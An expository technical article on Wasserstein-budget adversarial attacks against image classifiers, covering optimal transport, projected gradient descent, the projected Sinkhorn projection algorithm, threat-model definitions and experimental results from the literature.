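# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers under Wasserstein perturbation budgets

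## Adversarial examples and images as distributions of brightness

A Wasserstein adversarial attack makes a classifier mislabel an image by moving brightness between pixels. The attacker's budget limits the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. This measure comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution of material into another. The smallest total needed to turn one image into another is the Wasserstein distance between them. Most research on adversarial attacks instead measures how much pixel values change, regardless of where the pixels are.

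### Classifiers and the two forms of the attack problem

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns one of k labels, such as a digit from 0 to 9. The image is represented as a list x of n pixel values, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When f is a neural network, its last layer gives each label a probability, and f(x) is the label with the highest one. Training lowers a loss ℓ(x, y), which grows as the probability of the true label y falls. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.

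In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after changes a person hardly notices. They found such images for every network they studied. Some of their tests used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Even with random noise at a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, about half of the images still received the right label. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size, and an attack is a search for a direction that causes misclassification.

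Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial vulnerability to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. When thousands of pixels each shift slightly in a direction that worsens the prediction, the small effects add up. This weakness has persisted through many generations of models. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes substantial drops in performance under attack in systems with state-of-the-art accuracy.

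There are two standard ways to pose the attacker's problem. Write δ for the change to the image and ‖δ‖ for its size, however one chooses to measure it. The minimum-norm form asks for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The fixed-budget form sets a limit ε in advance and asks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise ℓ(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

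In both the minimum-norm and fixed-budget forms, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues used the minimum-norm form and targeted a particular wrong label. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label, and searched for a weight at which the label flipped. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defined the attack by the fixed-budget form because it also defines the goal for a robust model, which is a low loss at every point of the allowed set.

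The fixed-budget and minimum-norm forms are closely related. If the smallest successful change to an image has size r, a fixed-budget attack can succeed on that image if and only if ε is at least r. A fixed-budget attack on a test set gives the accuracy that remains at ε, whereas a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and these distances give the accuracy at every budget. The two forms do not match exactly, because the fixed-budget form maximises the loss as a proxy for a wrong label. With cross-entropy and ten labels, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer and a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but at losses in between the answer can be either. Both forms remain in use, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-norm attacks into ensembles for evaluating robustness.

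### Norms and projected gradient descent

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1, while an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

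The standard attack for a fixed budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs access to the model's gradients, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Starting from x, or from a random point in the allowed set, the attacker repeats two operations:

1. Take a step of length at most α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the ℓ∞ norm measures the step, this means adding α to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtracting α where it is negative. Under the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α.
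2. If the result w lies outside the allowed set, replace it by the nearest point inside, that is, the z in the set that minimises ‖w − z‖₂. This is the projection.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed step of length ε. PGD improves on it by correcting the direction at each step. For the common norms, the projection takes very little computation. An ℓ∞ projection clips each pixel's change to the interval from −ε to ε, and an ℓ2 projection scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer.

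The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, so PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, though they conceded that isolated, higher maxima could exist. Their experiments used ℓ∞ balls, where the projection is exact, so the results may not hold for an allowed set of another shape or for PGD with an approximate projection.

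ℓp norms are convenient, but they are a poor guide to how alike two images look. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) starts from this objection. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way leaves every ℓp distance between them unchanged, because the norm contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Moving a bright dot by one pixel therefore counts exactly as much as moving it across the whole image.

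### Brightness as mass

Optimal transport takes the positions of pixels into account. It treats each pixel as a location on a grid and the pixel's value as an amount of mass at that location. Let x and z be two images with the same total mass, which for now is 1. A transport plan is an n × n table Π of non-negative numbers, where Π_ij is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. The diagonal entry Π_ii is the mass that stays at pixel i. The entry C_ij of the cost matrix C is the cost of moving one unit of mass from i to j. For images, this is usually the straight-line distance between the two pixels, so it is 1 for horizontal or vertical neighbours and √2 for diagonal neighbours.

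The Wasserstein distance W(x, z) is the least total cost of any plan that turns x into z:

minimise Σ Π_ij C_ij over all Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i (row sums) and Σ_i Π_ij = z_j for every j (column sums).

The row sums ensure that the mass leaving pixel i and the mass staying there add up to the mass it started with, and the column sums ensure that pixel j ends with the value z_j. A pixel may split its mass among several destinations. Because the cost and the constraints are linear in Π, this is a linear program, which can be solved with reliable methods. The program is large, however, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a plan for it has 784², or 614,656, entries.

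*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a monograph by Peyré and Cuturi, includes a proof that W is a true distance whenever the costs C_ij are distances. W is then symmetric, it is zero only for identical images, and going through a third image is never shorter than going directly. The images within distance ε of x form the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which can replace the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball in either form of the attack problem.

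Every linear program has a dual problem with the same optimal value. *Computational Optimal Transport* explains the dual of the transport problem through a contractor who charges f_i to collect a unit of mass at pixel i and g_j to deliver one at pixel j. A customer who could move the unit directly for C_ij will refuse any offer in which f_i + g_j exceeds C_ij. Within that limit, the contractor sets prices to maximize the total bill, Σ f_i x_i + Σ g_j z_j. The bill under any acceptable prices is at most the cost of the cheapest plan, so it gives a lower bound on W, and the cost of any valid plan gives an upper bound. If the bill equals the cost of a plan, both the prices and the plan are optimal. A Wasserstein attack also caps the total transport cost, and this cap has its own dual variable, the transport price λ. Raising λ makes the solution move less mass.

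Solving the linear program directly is slow. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, reported that the running time of general-purpose solvers grows as n³ log n or worse, and proposed adding γ Σ Π_ij log Π_ij to the objective. This entropic regularisation penalises plans that concentrate their mass on a few routes. It also makes the best plan unique, with entries of the form u_i exp(−C_ij/γ) v_j, so only the scaling factors u and v remain to be found. Sinkhorn iteration finds them by rescaling the rows of the table to sum to x, then the columns to sum to z, and repeating until both hold. In Cuturi's tests, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the linear-programming solvers. It is less accurate, however, because a positive γ sends some mass along needlessly long routes. For pairs of MNIST digits, the computed distances stayed about 10% above the true distance even when the regularisation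 was weak. A smaller γ narrows the gap but needs more iterations.

### A row of six pixels

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) used a six-pixel image to contrast Wasserstein and ℓ∞ budgets. The contrast can be made exact with a single row of mass (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), bright on the left and dark on the right, where moving a unit of mass by one pixel costs 1.

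Suppose first that the attacker shifts the pattern one pixel to the right. Three portions of 1/3 each move one pixel, for a total transport cost of 1. Moving only the leftmost portion three pixels to the right has the same cost, so the optimal plan is not unique. The first pixel's brightness falls by 1/3 to zero, and the fourth pixel's rises by 1/3.

Now suppose the attacker spreads the mass evenly over the row instead, by moving half the mass of each of the three bright pixels, 1/6, three places to the right. The Wasserstein distance is 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5, but no pixel changes by more than 1/6.

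| Change | Resulting row | Wasserstein distance | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Even spread | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 1.5 | 1/6 | 0.41 |

Dual variables confirm that both plans move the brightness the shortest possible average distance. If the pixels are numbered from 1 to 6, with f_i = −i and g_j = j, then f_i + g_j = j − i. This never exceeds the distance between pixels i and j, so the dual constraints hold. The dual objective is then a lower bound on the average distance, and it equals the new row's centre of mass minus the original row's. The original row has its centre at 2, the shifted row at 3 and the even row at 3.5, so the lower bounds are 1 and 1.5, which match the average distances in the two plans.

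The shift is thus the smaller change in Wasserstein distance, but the larger in the ℓ∞ norm and, here, in the ℓ2 norm too. A Wasserstein budget of 1 permits the shift but not the even spread, while an ℓ∞ budget of 1/6 permits the even spread but not the shift. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness within one does not prove robustness within the other.

Entropic regularisation changes the plan for shifting the same row. As γ grows very large, the plan approaches one that splits each bright pixel's mass equally among the three destinations. That plan still produces the shifted row, but its transport cost is 11/9, or about 1.22, whereas the minimum is 1.

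### From image comparison to attack budget

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, and it was applied to images some thirty years before it was used in attacks. In *A Unified Approach to the Change of Resolution*, Peleg, Werman and Rom (1989) wanted to compare pictures that differ in sharpness or in number of grey levels. They represented a pixel of grey level g as a stack of g white pebbles, topped up with black ones to a fixed height. They then matched the pebbles of one picture with pebbles of the same colour in the other, and defined the distance between the pictures as the smallest possible total distance between matched pebbles. Their example has three small pictures, each showing a line of three white pixels through the centre, along a row, a column or a diagonal of the grid. All three are equally far apart by ordinary vector distance. By pebble matching, the diagonal is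 at distance 4 from both the row and the column, while the row and column are 4√2 (about 5.7) apart. This is closer to how people see the lines, since a line has to turn further to get from row to column than from row to diagonal.

Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) applied the idea to searching picture collections in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*. The name, which Jorge Stolfi had suggested, comes from picturing one distribution as a heap of earth and the other as a set of holes to fill. Rubner et al. mostly placed the mass in colour space rather than in the image plane. They summarised each picture as a handful of colour clusters and measured the work needed to turn one palette into another, so "distance" meant difference in colour. Pictures averaged fewer than nine clusters, which kept the linear program small enough for a database of 20,000 images. They reduced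 the computation further by comparing centres of mass first, which gives the same lower bound that settles the six-pixel example.

All this work measured the distance between two given images. In 2019, Wong and colleagues instead fixed a maximum distance from the original image and searched within it for an image that a classifier gets wrong. They returned to Peleg and colleagues' use of mass in the image plane, and ran PGD with the Wasserstein ball as the allowed set. The gradient step stays the same, but the projection has to change because no simple formula gives the nearest point of a Wasserstein ball. Finding that point means solving an optimisation problem over a full transport plan at every step of the attack.

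## What a Wasserstein budget permits

### The set of allowed images

Projection requires an exact definition of the allowed set. Let x be a greyscale image with total mass M, the sum of its pixel values. An image z belongs to the Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x if it meets three conditions:

1. z has the same total mass as x.
2. W(x, z) ≤ εM, with distance in pixels as the cost.
3. Every pixel of z lies between 0 and 1.

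The radius is thus a share of the mass multiplied by a distance. In *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates* (2019), the notes to their released code, Wong and colleagues explain a radius of 0.1 as moving 10% of the mass by one pixel. The same budget also allows moving 5% of the mass by two pixels or 1% by ten. For a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, it allows moving the full brightness of ten white pixels to neighbouring positions. The shortest move is one pixel, so at most εM units of mass can move. Each unit counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the absolute pixel changes add up to at most 2εM.

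Because the budget is proportional to M, a bright image gets a larger one than a dark image. The attacker can only move brightness that is already in the image. In an example from Wong and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attack changes the entire empty background of a handwritten six, while the Wasserstein attack leaves the background unchanged. The attacker may brighten a distant black pixel, but the brightness has to move all the way from the nearest stroke, which uses more of the budget. An entirely white image cannot be changed, because every pixel is already at the maximum of 1 and none can receive mass from another.

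The p-Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of mass by the distance it moves raised to the power p, adds up the results, and takes the p-th root of the total. Moving 1% of the mass by ten pixels adds 0.1 to the total when p = 1 and 1 when p = 2, so p = 2 favours many short moves over a few long ones. Wong's package supports both values, and its cost function uses p = 2 by default. Moving 10% of the mass by one pixel adds 0.1 to the total in both cases, so describing the radius this way does not show which p is in use. The experiments discussed here use p = 1.

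The Wasserstein ball surrounds a single image. *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) instead gives the attacker one budget for shifting a whole data distribution.

### The dimming flaw

A threat model is the formal statement of what an attacker may do. If it drops the condition on total mass and instead scales both images to a mass of 1 before comparing them, an attacker can dim an image without using any of the budget. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) showed the effect of this in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. They took the MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks and divided every pixel of every test image by 30. Scaling to unit mass undoes the division, so each dimmed image is at distance 0 from its original, but the classifier got 86% of the dimmed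 images wrong.

This is a flaw in the written definition more than in Wong and colleagues' attack. Their algorithm works on images of unit mass but multiplies the result by the original total, so it never dims an image. However, a claim of robustness covers every perturbation the definition allows, so a classifier that fails at distance 0 is not robust at any radius.

Hu and colleagues repaired the definition by adding the missing conditions:

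B(x, ε) = {x′ : W_p(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x‖₁ = ‖x′‖₁, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1}.

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values, which is the image's total mass. W_p still compares the scaled images.

The repair is complete for greyscale images, but the formula, taken literally, leaves a smaller gap for colour images. Hu and colleagues scale the red, green and blue channels separately before measuring distance, but they fix only the total mass of all three. An attacker could therefore dim the red channel and brighten the green one by the same amount of mass. Each channel would look the same as before once scaled, so the change in colour would add nothing to the measured distance. Their projection does not produce such changes, because it moves mass only within a channel and so preserves each channel's total. Requiring each channel to keep its original mass would put that restriction into the definition.

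### Three conventions for the radius

Wong and colleagues scale the image to unit mass and limit the Wasserstein distance to ε. Wu and colleagues leave the image unscaled and set the budget to δ = εM, where M is the image's total mass. The two rules are equivalent because dividing the original and perturbed images by M also divides the distance between them by M. Wu and colleagues therefore list the older attack and their own under the same values of ε.

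In a colour image, Wu and colleagues count every channel value as a separate entry of x, and one budget covers all of them. The attacker may spend it all on the blue channel or spread it over the three. Hu and colleagues instead define the distance as a sum over separately scaled channels. To compare the rules, let s be a channel's share of the image's mass and w the distance that the channel's mass travels on average, with the mass that stays put counted as 0. The single budget limits a weighted average,

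s_R w_R + s_G w_G + s_B w_B ≤ ε,

whereas the sum over channels gives

w_R + w_G + w_B ≤ ε.

If the channels have equal mass, the second figure is three times the first. Otherwise the ratio depends on where the attacker moves mass. Suppose red holds 50% of the mass, green 30% and blue 20%. Moving a tenth of the red mass by one pixel gives a distance of 0.05 under the single budget and 0.1 under the sum. Doing the same in the blue channel gives 0.02 and 0.1. The ratio is 2 for red and 5 for blue, so no single factor converts a radius between the two rules for all colour images.

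It is also doubtful that Hu and colleagues used their own formula for every measurement. They report an average Wasserstein distance of 3.7 for shifting CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 20% of their width, against 4.2 for MNIST digits. The photographs are slightly wider and have three channels, so a sum over channels should be well above the figure for digits, even after allowing for content lost at the edges. The 3.7 fits much better with a single unit of mass spread over the whole image.

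Hu's accuracy tables add another complication by listing ε multiplied by the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a column headed 100 means ε = 100/784, or about 0.128, and Wu's radius of 0.1 corresponds to 78.4 on Hu's scale. For CIFAR-10, the pixel count could mean 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions or 3,072 channel values, so a column headed 100 could mean a radius of about 0.098 or 0.033.

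The instructions for Hu and colleagues' code suggest a multiplier of 3,072 rather than 1,024. They show a sample run in which 59.8% of images are still classified correctly at a radius of 0.005, after five of 400 increases. If the increases are equal, the run ends at a radius of 0.4. Multiplying that by 3,072 gives 1,229, enough to fill the last column of the main table, which is headed 1,000, while multiplying by 1,024 gives only 410. The accuracy also fits 3,072 better. With that multiplier, 0.005 becomes about 15, and the table gives accuracies of 68% at 10 and 58% at 20 for the CIFAR-10 model trained by Wong and colleagues. With 1,024, it becomes about 5, where the table gives 76%. The instructions do not name the sample run's data set, so CIFAR-10 is an inference, but the corresponding MNIST model is far too accurate at that radius to have produced the 59.8% figure.

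Comparisons also have to account for resolution, because the transport cost measures distance in pixels. One pixel is about 3% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.5% of the width of a 224-pixel image. The same radius therefore allows much larger movements, relative to the objects shown, in CIFAR-10 images.

### Local transport plans

The full definition lets mass move anywhere within its channel, which becomes impractical to compute as images grow. Wu and colleagues attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels in three channels. Each image has 150,528 values, so a transport plan between all of them has over 22 billion entries. Ruling out movement between channels removes two thirds of these entries but still leaves about 7.6 billion for a single image, which take up about 30 gigabytes at four bytes each.

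Wong and colleagues restricted the attack to local transport plans, in which mass may move only within a small window around its starting pixel, and Wu and colleagues later adopted the same restriction. With a 5×5 window, the mass at each pixel has 25 possible destinations, including that pixel, so a plan for an ImageNet photograph needs about 3.8 million entries. Under this restriction, the number of entries grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square.

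Any image found in this way also belongs to the full Wasserstein ball, because a local plan is a valid transport plan and its transport cost is never less than the true distance. But the full ball also contains images that no local plan can reach within the budget. An attack confined to a window may therefore miss adversarial examples, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than the stated radius suggests.

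A 5×5 window extends two pixels in each direction from its centre, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, it cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels, whatever the radius. The longest move, to a corner of the window, is 2√2 (about 2.83) pixels. No plan can move mass farther than that on average, so raising ε above 2.83 does not help the attacker. The window also excludes some ordinary changes, such as a shift by 10% of the image width, which is 2.8 pixels on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10.

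### The argument from natural changes

People barely notice when a picture shifts or turns slightly, and they would give it the same label. Such changes are small in Wasserstein distance but can be very large in an ℓp norm, which is the main argument for preferring a Wasserstein budget to an ℓp budget. A classifier that stays correct throughout a small Wasserstein ball should therefore withstand these changes. Wong and colleagues use translations and rotations to motivate the measure in the notes to their code, and Wu and colleagues write that a slight translation or rotation usually changes the Wasserstein distance only a little.

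There is little doubt that people tolerate slight shifts, but there is much less evidence for the broader idea that Wasserstein distance tracks perceived change. Examples such as Peleg's three lines make it plausible, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues asked people to compare Wasserstein perturbations with others of equal size. Lager, Mordant and Moscovich provide some indirect support in *Quantifying the Noise Sensitivity of the Wasserstein Metric for Images*. They proved bounds on how much random pixel noise changes the measured distance between images, and showed that Wasserstein measures can be more robust to this noise than Euclidean distance. Their result concerns the stability of the measurement, so it would still take a study of human judgements to show that the measurement matches what people see.

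The radius of a Wasserstein ball is the length, in pixels, of the longest shift it contains, at least for a picture with dark margins, where nothing leaves the frame. Shifting such a picture by one pixel moves all of its mass by one pixel, and by the centre-of-mass bound no transport plan can give a smaller distance, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The longest shift in a ball of radius 0.1 is therefore a tenth of a pixel, which ordinary interpolation produces by blending 90% of the original with 10% of a copy moved by one pixel.

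Hu and colleagues measured the cost of common changes over the whole of both test sets. In one respect their figures support the argument. As the shift of an MNIST digit grows from 5% to 10% and 20% of the width, the average Wasserstein distance rises from 1.0 to 2.2 and 4.2, roughly in proportion, while the ℓ2 distance rises only from 5.2 to 8.1 and 10.3. Wasserstein distance keeps registering how far the digit has moved after the ℓ2 norm has begun to level off. (The averages lie below the full length of the shift, 1.4 pixels at 5%, as they would if the shifts varied up to that limit.)

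These distances are very large for an attack budget, though. Hu and colleagues needed an average radius of only 0.135 to defeat a standard MNIST classifier. Wu and colleagues reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, which corresponds to a shift of one two-hundredth of a pixel. A 5% translation has a Wasserstein distance of about 1.0 on both data sets, or roughly seven times the MNIST radius and 200 times the CIFAR-10 radius. Natural changes move nearly all of the mass a short way, whereas an attack moves only the small amount that does the most damage. A defence could therefore stop every attack at the smaller radii without covering any visible translation.

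### Does Wasserstein training help against natural changes?

What a classifier learns from Wasserstein attacks might still carry over to larger natural changes. Hu and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. They trained an MNIST model for 100 passes through the data and a CIFAR-10 model for 200, raising the radius from 0.1 to 10 during training. Perturbations confined to a 5×5 window cannot reach a radius of 10, so if the training kept Wong's window, the last increases had no effect. They then applied fixed translations, rotations and Gaussian blurs, with no attacker choosing the worst case.

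The table lists the distances they measured alongside the percentage accuracy of a standard model and the Wasserstein-trained one. It measures blur by the width of the kernel, the square of pixels over which the blur spreads each pixel's brightness.

| Change | MNIST distance | Standard | Trained | CIFAR-10 distance | Standard | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
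| Translation, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, width 3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
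| Blur, width 5 | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, width 7 | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Wasserstein training clearly helps only against blur on CIFAR-10. The gain is largest at width 3, where the trained model classifies 69.5% of images correctly and the standard model 35.1%. The trained model is also 6.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20°, though Hu and colleagues do not count this as a success. The standard model does better in almost every other test, partly because Wasserstein training lowers accuracy on unchanged images by 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, rotation lowers the trained model's accuracy less than the standard model's, by 3.1 points compared with 8.2 at 10°. On MNIST, it lowers the trained model's accuracy more.

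The gain against blur may come from how the training images were made. Hu and colleagues projected with entropic regularisation, which spreads mass out much as a blur does. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the same kind of training did not help against blur on MNIST.

The results also show that distance alone is a poor guide to how much a change harms accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a width-3 blur and a 5° rotation both lie at a distance of 0.8, but the blur lowers the standard model's accuracy by 59.7 points and the rotation by 3.2. Translation, at a slightly greater distance, lowers it by only 0.3 points, probably because networks for CIFAR-10 are usually trained on randomly cropped images, which include shifted objects. Similarly, the trained MNIST model keeps 14% accuracy under attack at a radius of about 1.02, but 91.2% on 5% translations, which lie at nearly the same distance. Robustness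 throughout the ball would be enough to handle the translations, but a model can handle most of them without it.

### Stronger defences or smoother movements

Hu and colleagues offer two replies to these results. One is that adversarial training has not yet reached a large enough radius, and that a model robust at that radius should also withstand natural changes. This is logically right, because such a model would be correct on every image in a ball that contains those changes. But the ball would have to be very large. A radius of 1, just enough for a one-pixel shift, also lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by ten pixels. In a handwritten digit, that could erase part of a stroke and redraw it elsewhere. For some digits this might change the correct label, and then a classifier should change its prediction too.

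Their other reply is to restrict how the mass may move. In a translation all of it moves the same way, and in a rotation or a blur the movement follows a regular pattern, whereas a general transport plan can send neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the variance of the movements. For an image of unit mass, with i and j standing for the positions of pixels, this is

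Σ Π_ij ‖j − i‖² − ‖Σ Π_ij (j − i)‖².

A pure translation of any length has variance 0 because all the mass moves the same distance in the same direction. Moving 10% of the mass by one pixel and leaving the rest in place has variance 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. A variance limit below 0.09 would therefore allow long translations but exclude this change.

The same rule works less well for rotations. When an image turns about its centre of mass, the movements on opposite sides cancel, so the variance equals the average squared distance. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.5 for a 5° rotation of MNIST digits, which implies a variance of at least 0.25. A limit loose enough to allow this rotation would also allow the 10% change and any attack that moves less mass by one pixel. Limiting the variance therefore favours translations rather than smooth movement in general. It also makes the attacker's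 problem harder to solve because the average of two allowed plans may break the limit, so the set of allowed plans is no longer convex.

As a simpler alternative, Hu and colleagues propose filtering the gradient before each step so that only its broad, slowly varying pattern guides the attack. They leave open how closely the resulting perturbations would resemble natural changes.

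## Approximate projection with the projected Sinkhorn method

### Why projection is hard here

Projecting onto an ℓp ball takes only a quick calculation, such as clipping or rescaling. For a Wasserstein ball, even checking whether an image lies inside requires solving a linear program. Finding the nearest image inside the ball is harder because both the transport plan and the resulting image are unknown.

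Let x be the original image, scaled to a mass of 1, and let w be the point that the gradient step reaches, on the same scale. The projection of w is the image z that solves

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² over z ≥ 0 and Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i, Σ_i Π_ij = z_j for every j, and Σ Π_ij C_ij ≤ ε.

An image z is in the ball if some transport plan turns x into z at a cost of at most ε, so the projection searches over images and plans together. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems, but Wong and colleagues rejected them as too slow because an attack needs a new projection after every gradient step. Their tests allowed up to 200 steps per image on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10, which is up to two million and four million projections over test sets of 10,000 images each.

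Their projected Sinkhorn method borrows Cuturi's remedy for slow transport problems. It keeps all the constraints and adds entropic regularisation to the objective:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² + γ Σ Π_ij log Π_ij.

Wong and colleagues use the reciprocal of γ, which they set to 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Deriving the dual

Dividing the objective by γ simplifies the algebra without changing the solution. Each constraint then gets a multiplier: α_i for the row sum of pixel i, β_j for the column sum of pixel j, and the transport price λ ≥ 0 for the budget. (Because of the division, the price in the original units is γλ.) Together they form the Lagrangian

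L = ‖w − z‖₂²/(2γ) + Σ Π_ij log Π_ij + Σ_i α_i (x_i − Σ_j Π_ij) + Σ_j β_j (z_j − Σ_i Π_ij) + λ(Σ Π_ij C_ij − ε).

For fixed multipliers, L is smallest where its derivatives vanish. The derivative with respect to Π_ij is log Π_ij + 1 + λC_ij − α_i − β_j, and the derivative with respect to z_j is (z_j − w_j)/γ + β_j. Setting both to zero gives

Π_ij = exp(α_i + β_j − λC_ij − 1) and z_j = w_j − γβ_j.

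The amount moving from i to j thus falls off exponentially with distance, and it falls off faster when λ is higher. A positive β_j means that the projection darkens pixel j, and a negative one that it brightens it. Substituting both formulas into L leaves the dual problem, which is to maximise

g(α, β, λ) = Σ α_i x_i + Σ β_j w_j − (γ/2) Σ β_j² − λε − Σ exp(α_i + β_j − λC_ij − 1)

over all α and β and all λ ≥ 0. For an MNIST digit, this problem has 1,569 unknowns, compared with more than 615,000 in the original. Cuturi's problem, in which both images are given, has neither the squared term in β nor the price λ.

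### One iteration

The algorithm updates one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. It starts with every α_i and β_j at log(1/n) and λ at 1, then repeats three updates.

1. Rows. The derivative of g with respect to α_i is zero when

   α_i = log x_i − log Σ_j exp(β_j − λC_ij − 1).

This rescales row i of the plan so that it sums to x_i, as in ordinary Sinkhorn iteration. A black pixel has x_i = 0, so its row becomes zero.

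2. Columns. Ordinary Sinkhorn iteration would now rescale each column to a known target. Here the target is z_j = w_j − γβ_j, which itself depends on β_j. With s_j = Σ_i exp(α_i − λC_ij − 1), the condition is

   w_j − γβ_j = s_j exp(β_j).

   The unknown β_j appears both inside and outside the exponential, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. The Lambert W function can. For a positive number a, W(a) is the number t that satisfies t·eᵗ = a, so W(e) = 1, for example. The solution is

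   β_j = w_j/γ − W((s_j/γ) exp(w_j/γ)).

3. Price. No formula gives the best λ directly, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which divides the slope of g by its curvature:

   λ ← λ + t (Σ Π_ij C_ij − ε) / Σ Π_ij C_ij².

The algorithm raises λ if the current plan's transport cost exceeds the budget and lowers λ if the cost is below the budget. The factor t starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it as needed to keep λ nonnegative.

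Once the variables converge, the projected image is z_j = w_j − γβ_j, and the attack does not use the transport plan again. By the column formula, z_j also equals γ W((s_j/γ) exp(w_j/γ)), which is positive even if the gradient step made w_j negative.

An image with two neighbouring pixels illustrates the updates. Suppose the first pixel holds all the mass, so x = (1, 0), the gradient step reaches w = (0.5, 0.5), and the budget is ε = 0.2. The allowed image nearest to w is (0.8, 0.2), which moves a fifth of the mass by one pixel. With γ = 0.1, the first iteration gives z = (0.591, 0.506). This image has a total mass of 1.097 instead of 1, and its plan has a transport cost of 0.506, which exceeds the budget. The Newton step therefore raises the multiplier on the budget constraint from 1 to about 1.6, so that less mass moves in the next iteration. At convergence the answer is (0.8, 0.2), the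 same as for exact projection, because the mass has only one possible route and the budget is used up, so the entropy term cannot change the plan.

### Cost

Each iteration performs eight operations on n × n tables, so the computation per iteration grows as n². Ordinary Sinkhorn iteration performs two such operations. Restricting the transport plan to a local k × k window reduces the growth to n·k². For an MNIST digit and a 5×5 window, each table shrinks to 19,600 entries. Wong and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, with the same window size, the method typically converged in 30 to 40 iterations. Each iteration took about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images on one graphics processor, so projecting a batch takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. An attack that used all 400 steps on all 10,000 test images would need roughly seven to nine hours for projection alone.

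A 3×3 window clearly weakened the attack on an MNIST model with proven ℓ∞ robustness, while the larger windows tested, up to 7×7, performed about as well as 5×5.

The operation count understates the time spent evaluating the Lambert W function. Each iteration evaluates it only n times, and the analysis counts each evaluation as one operation, but in practice each evaluation runs its own root-finding routine. In timings by Wu and colleagues, these evaluations took 26% of the time per iteration on MNIST, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet.

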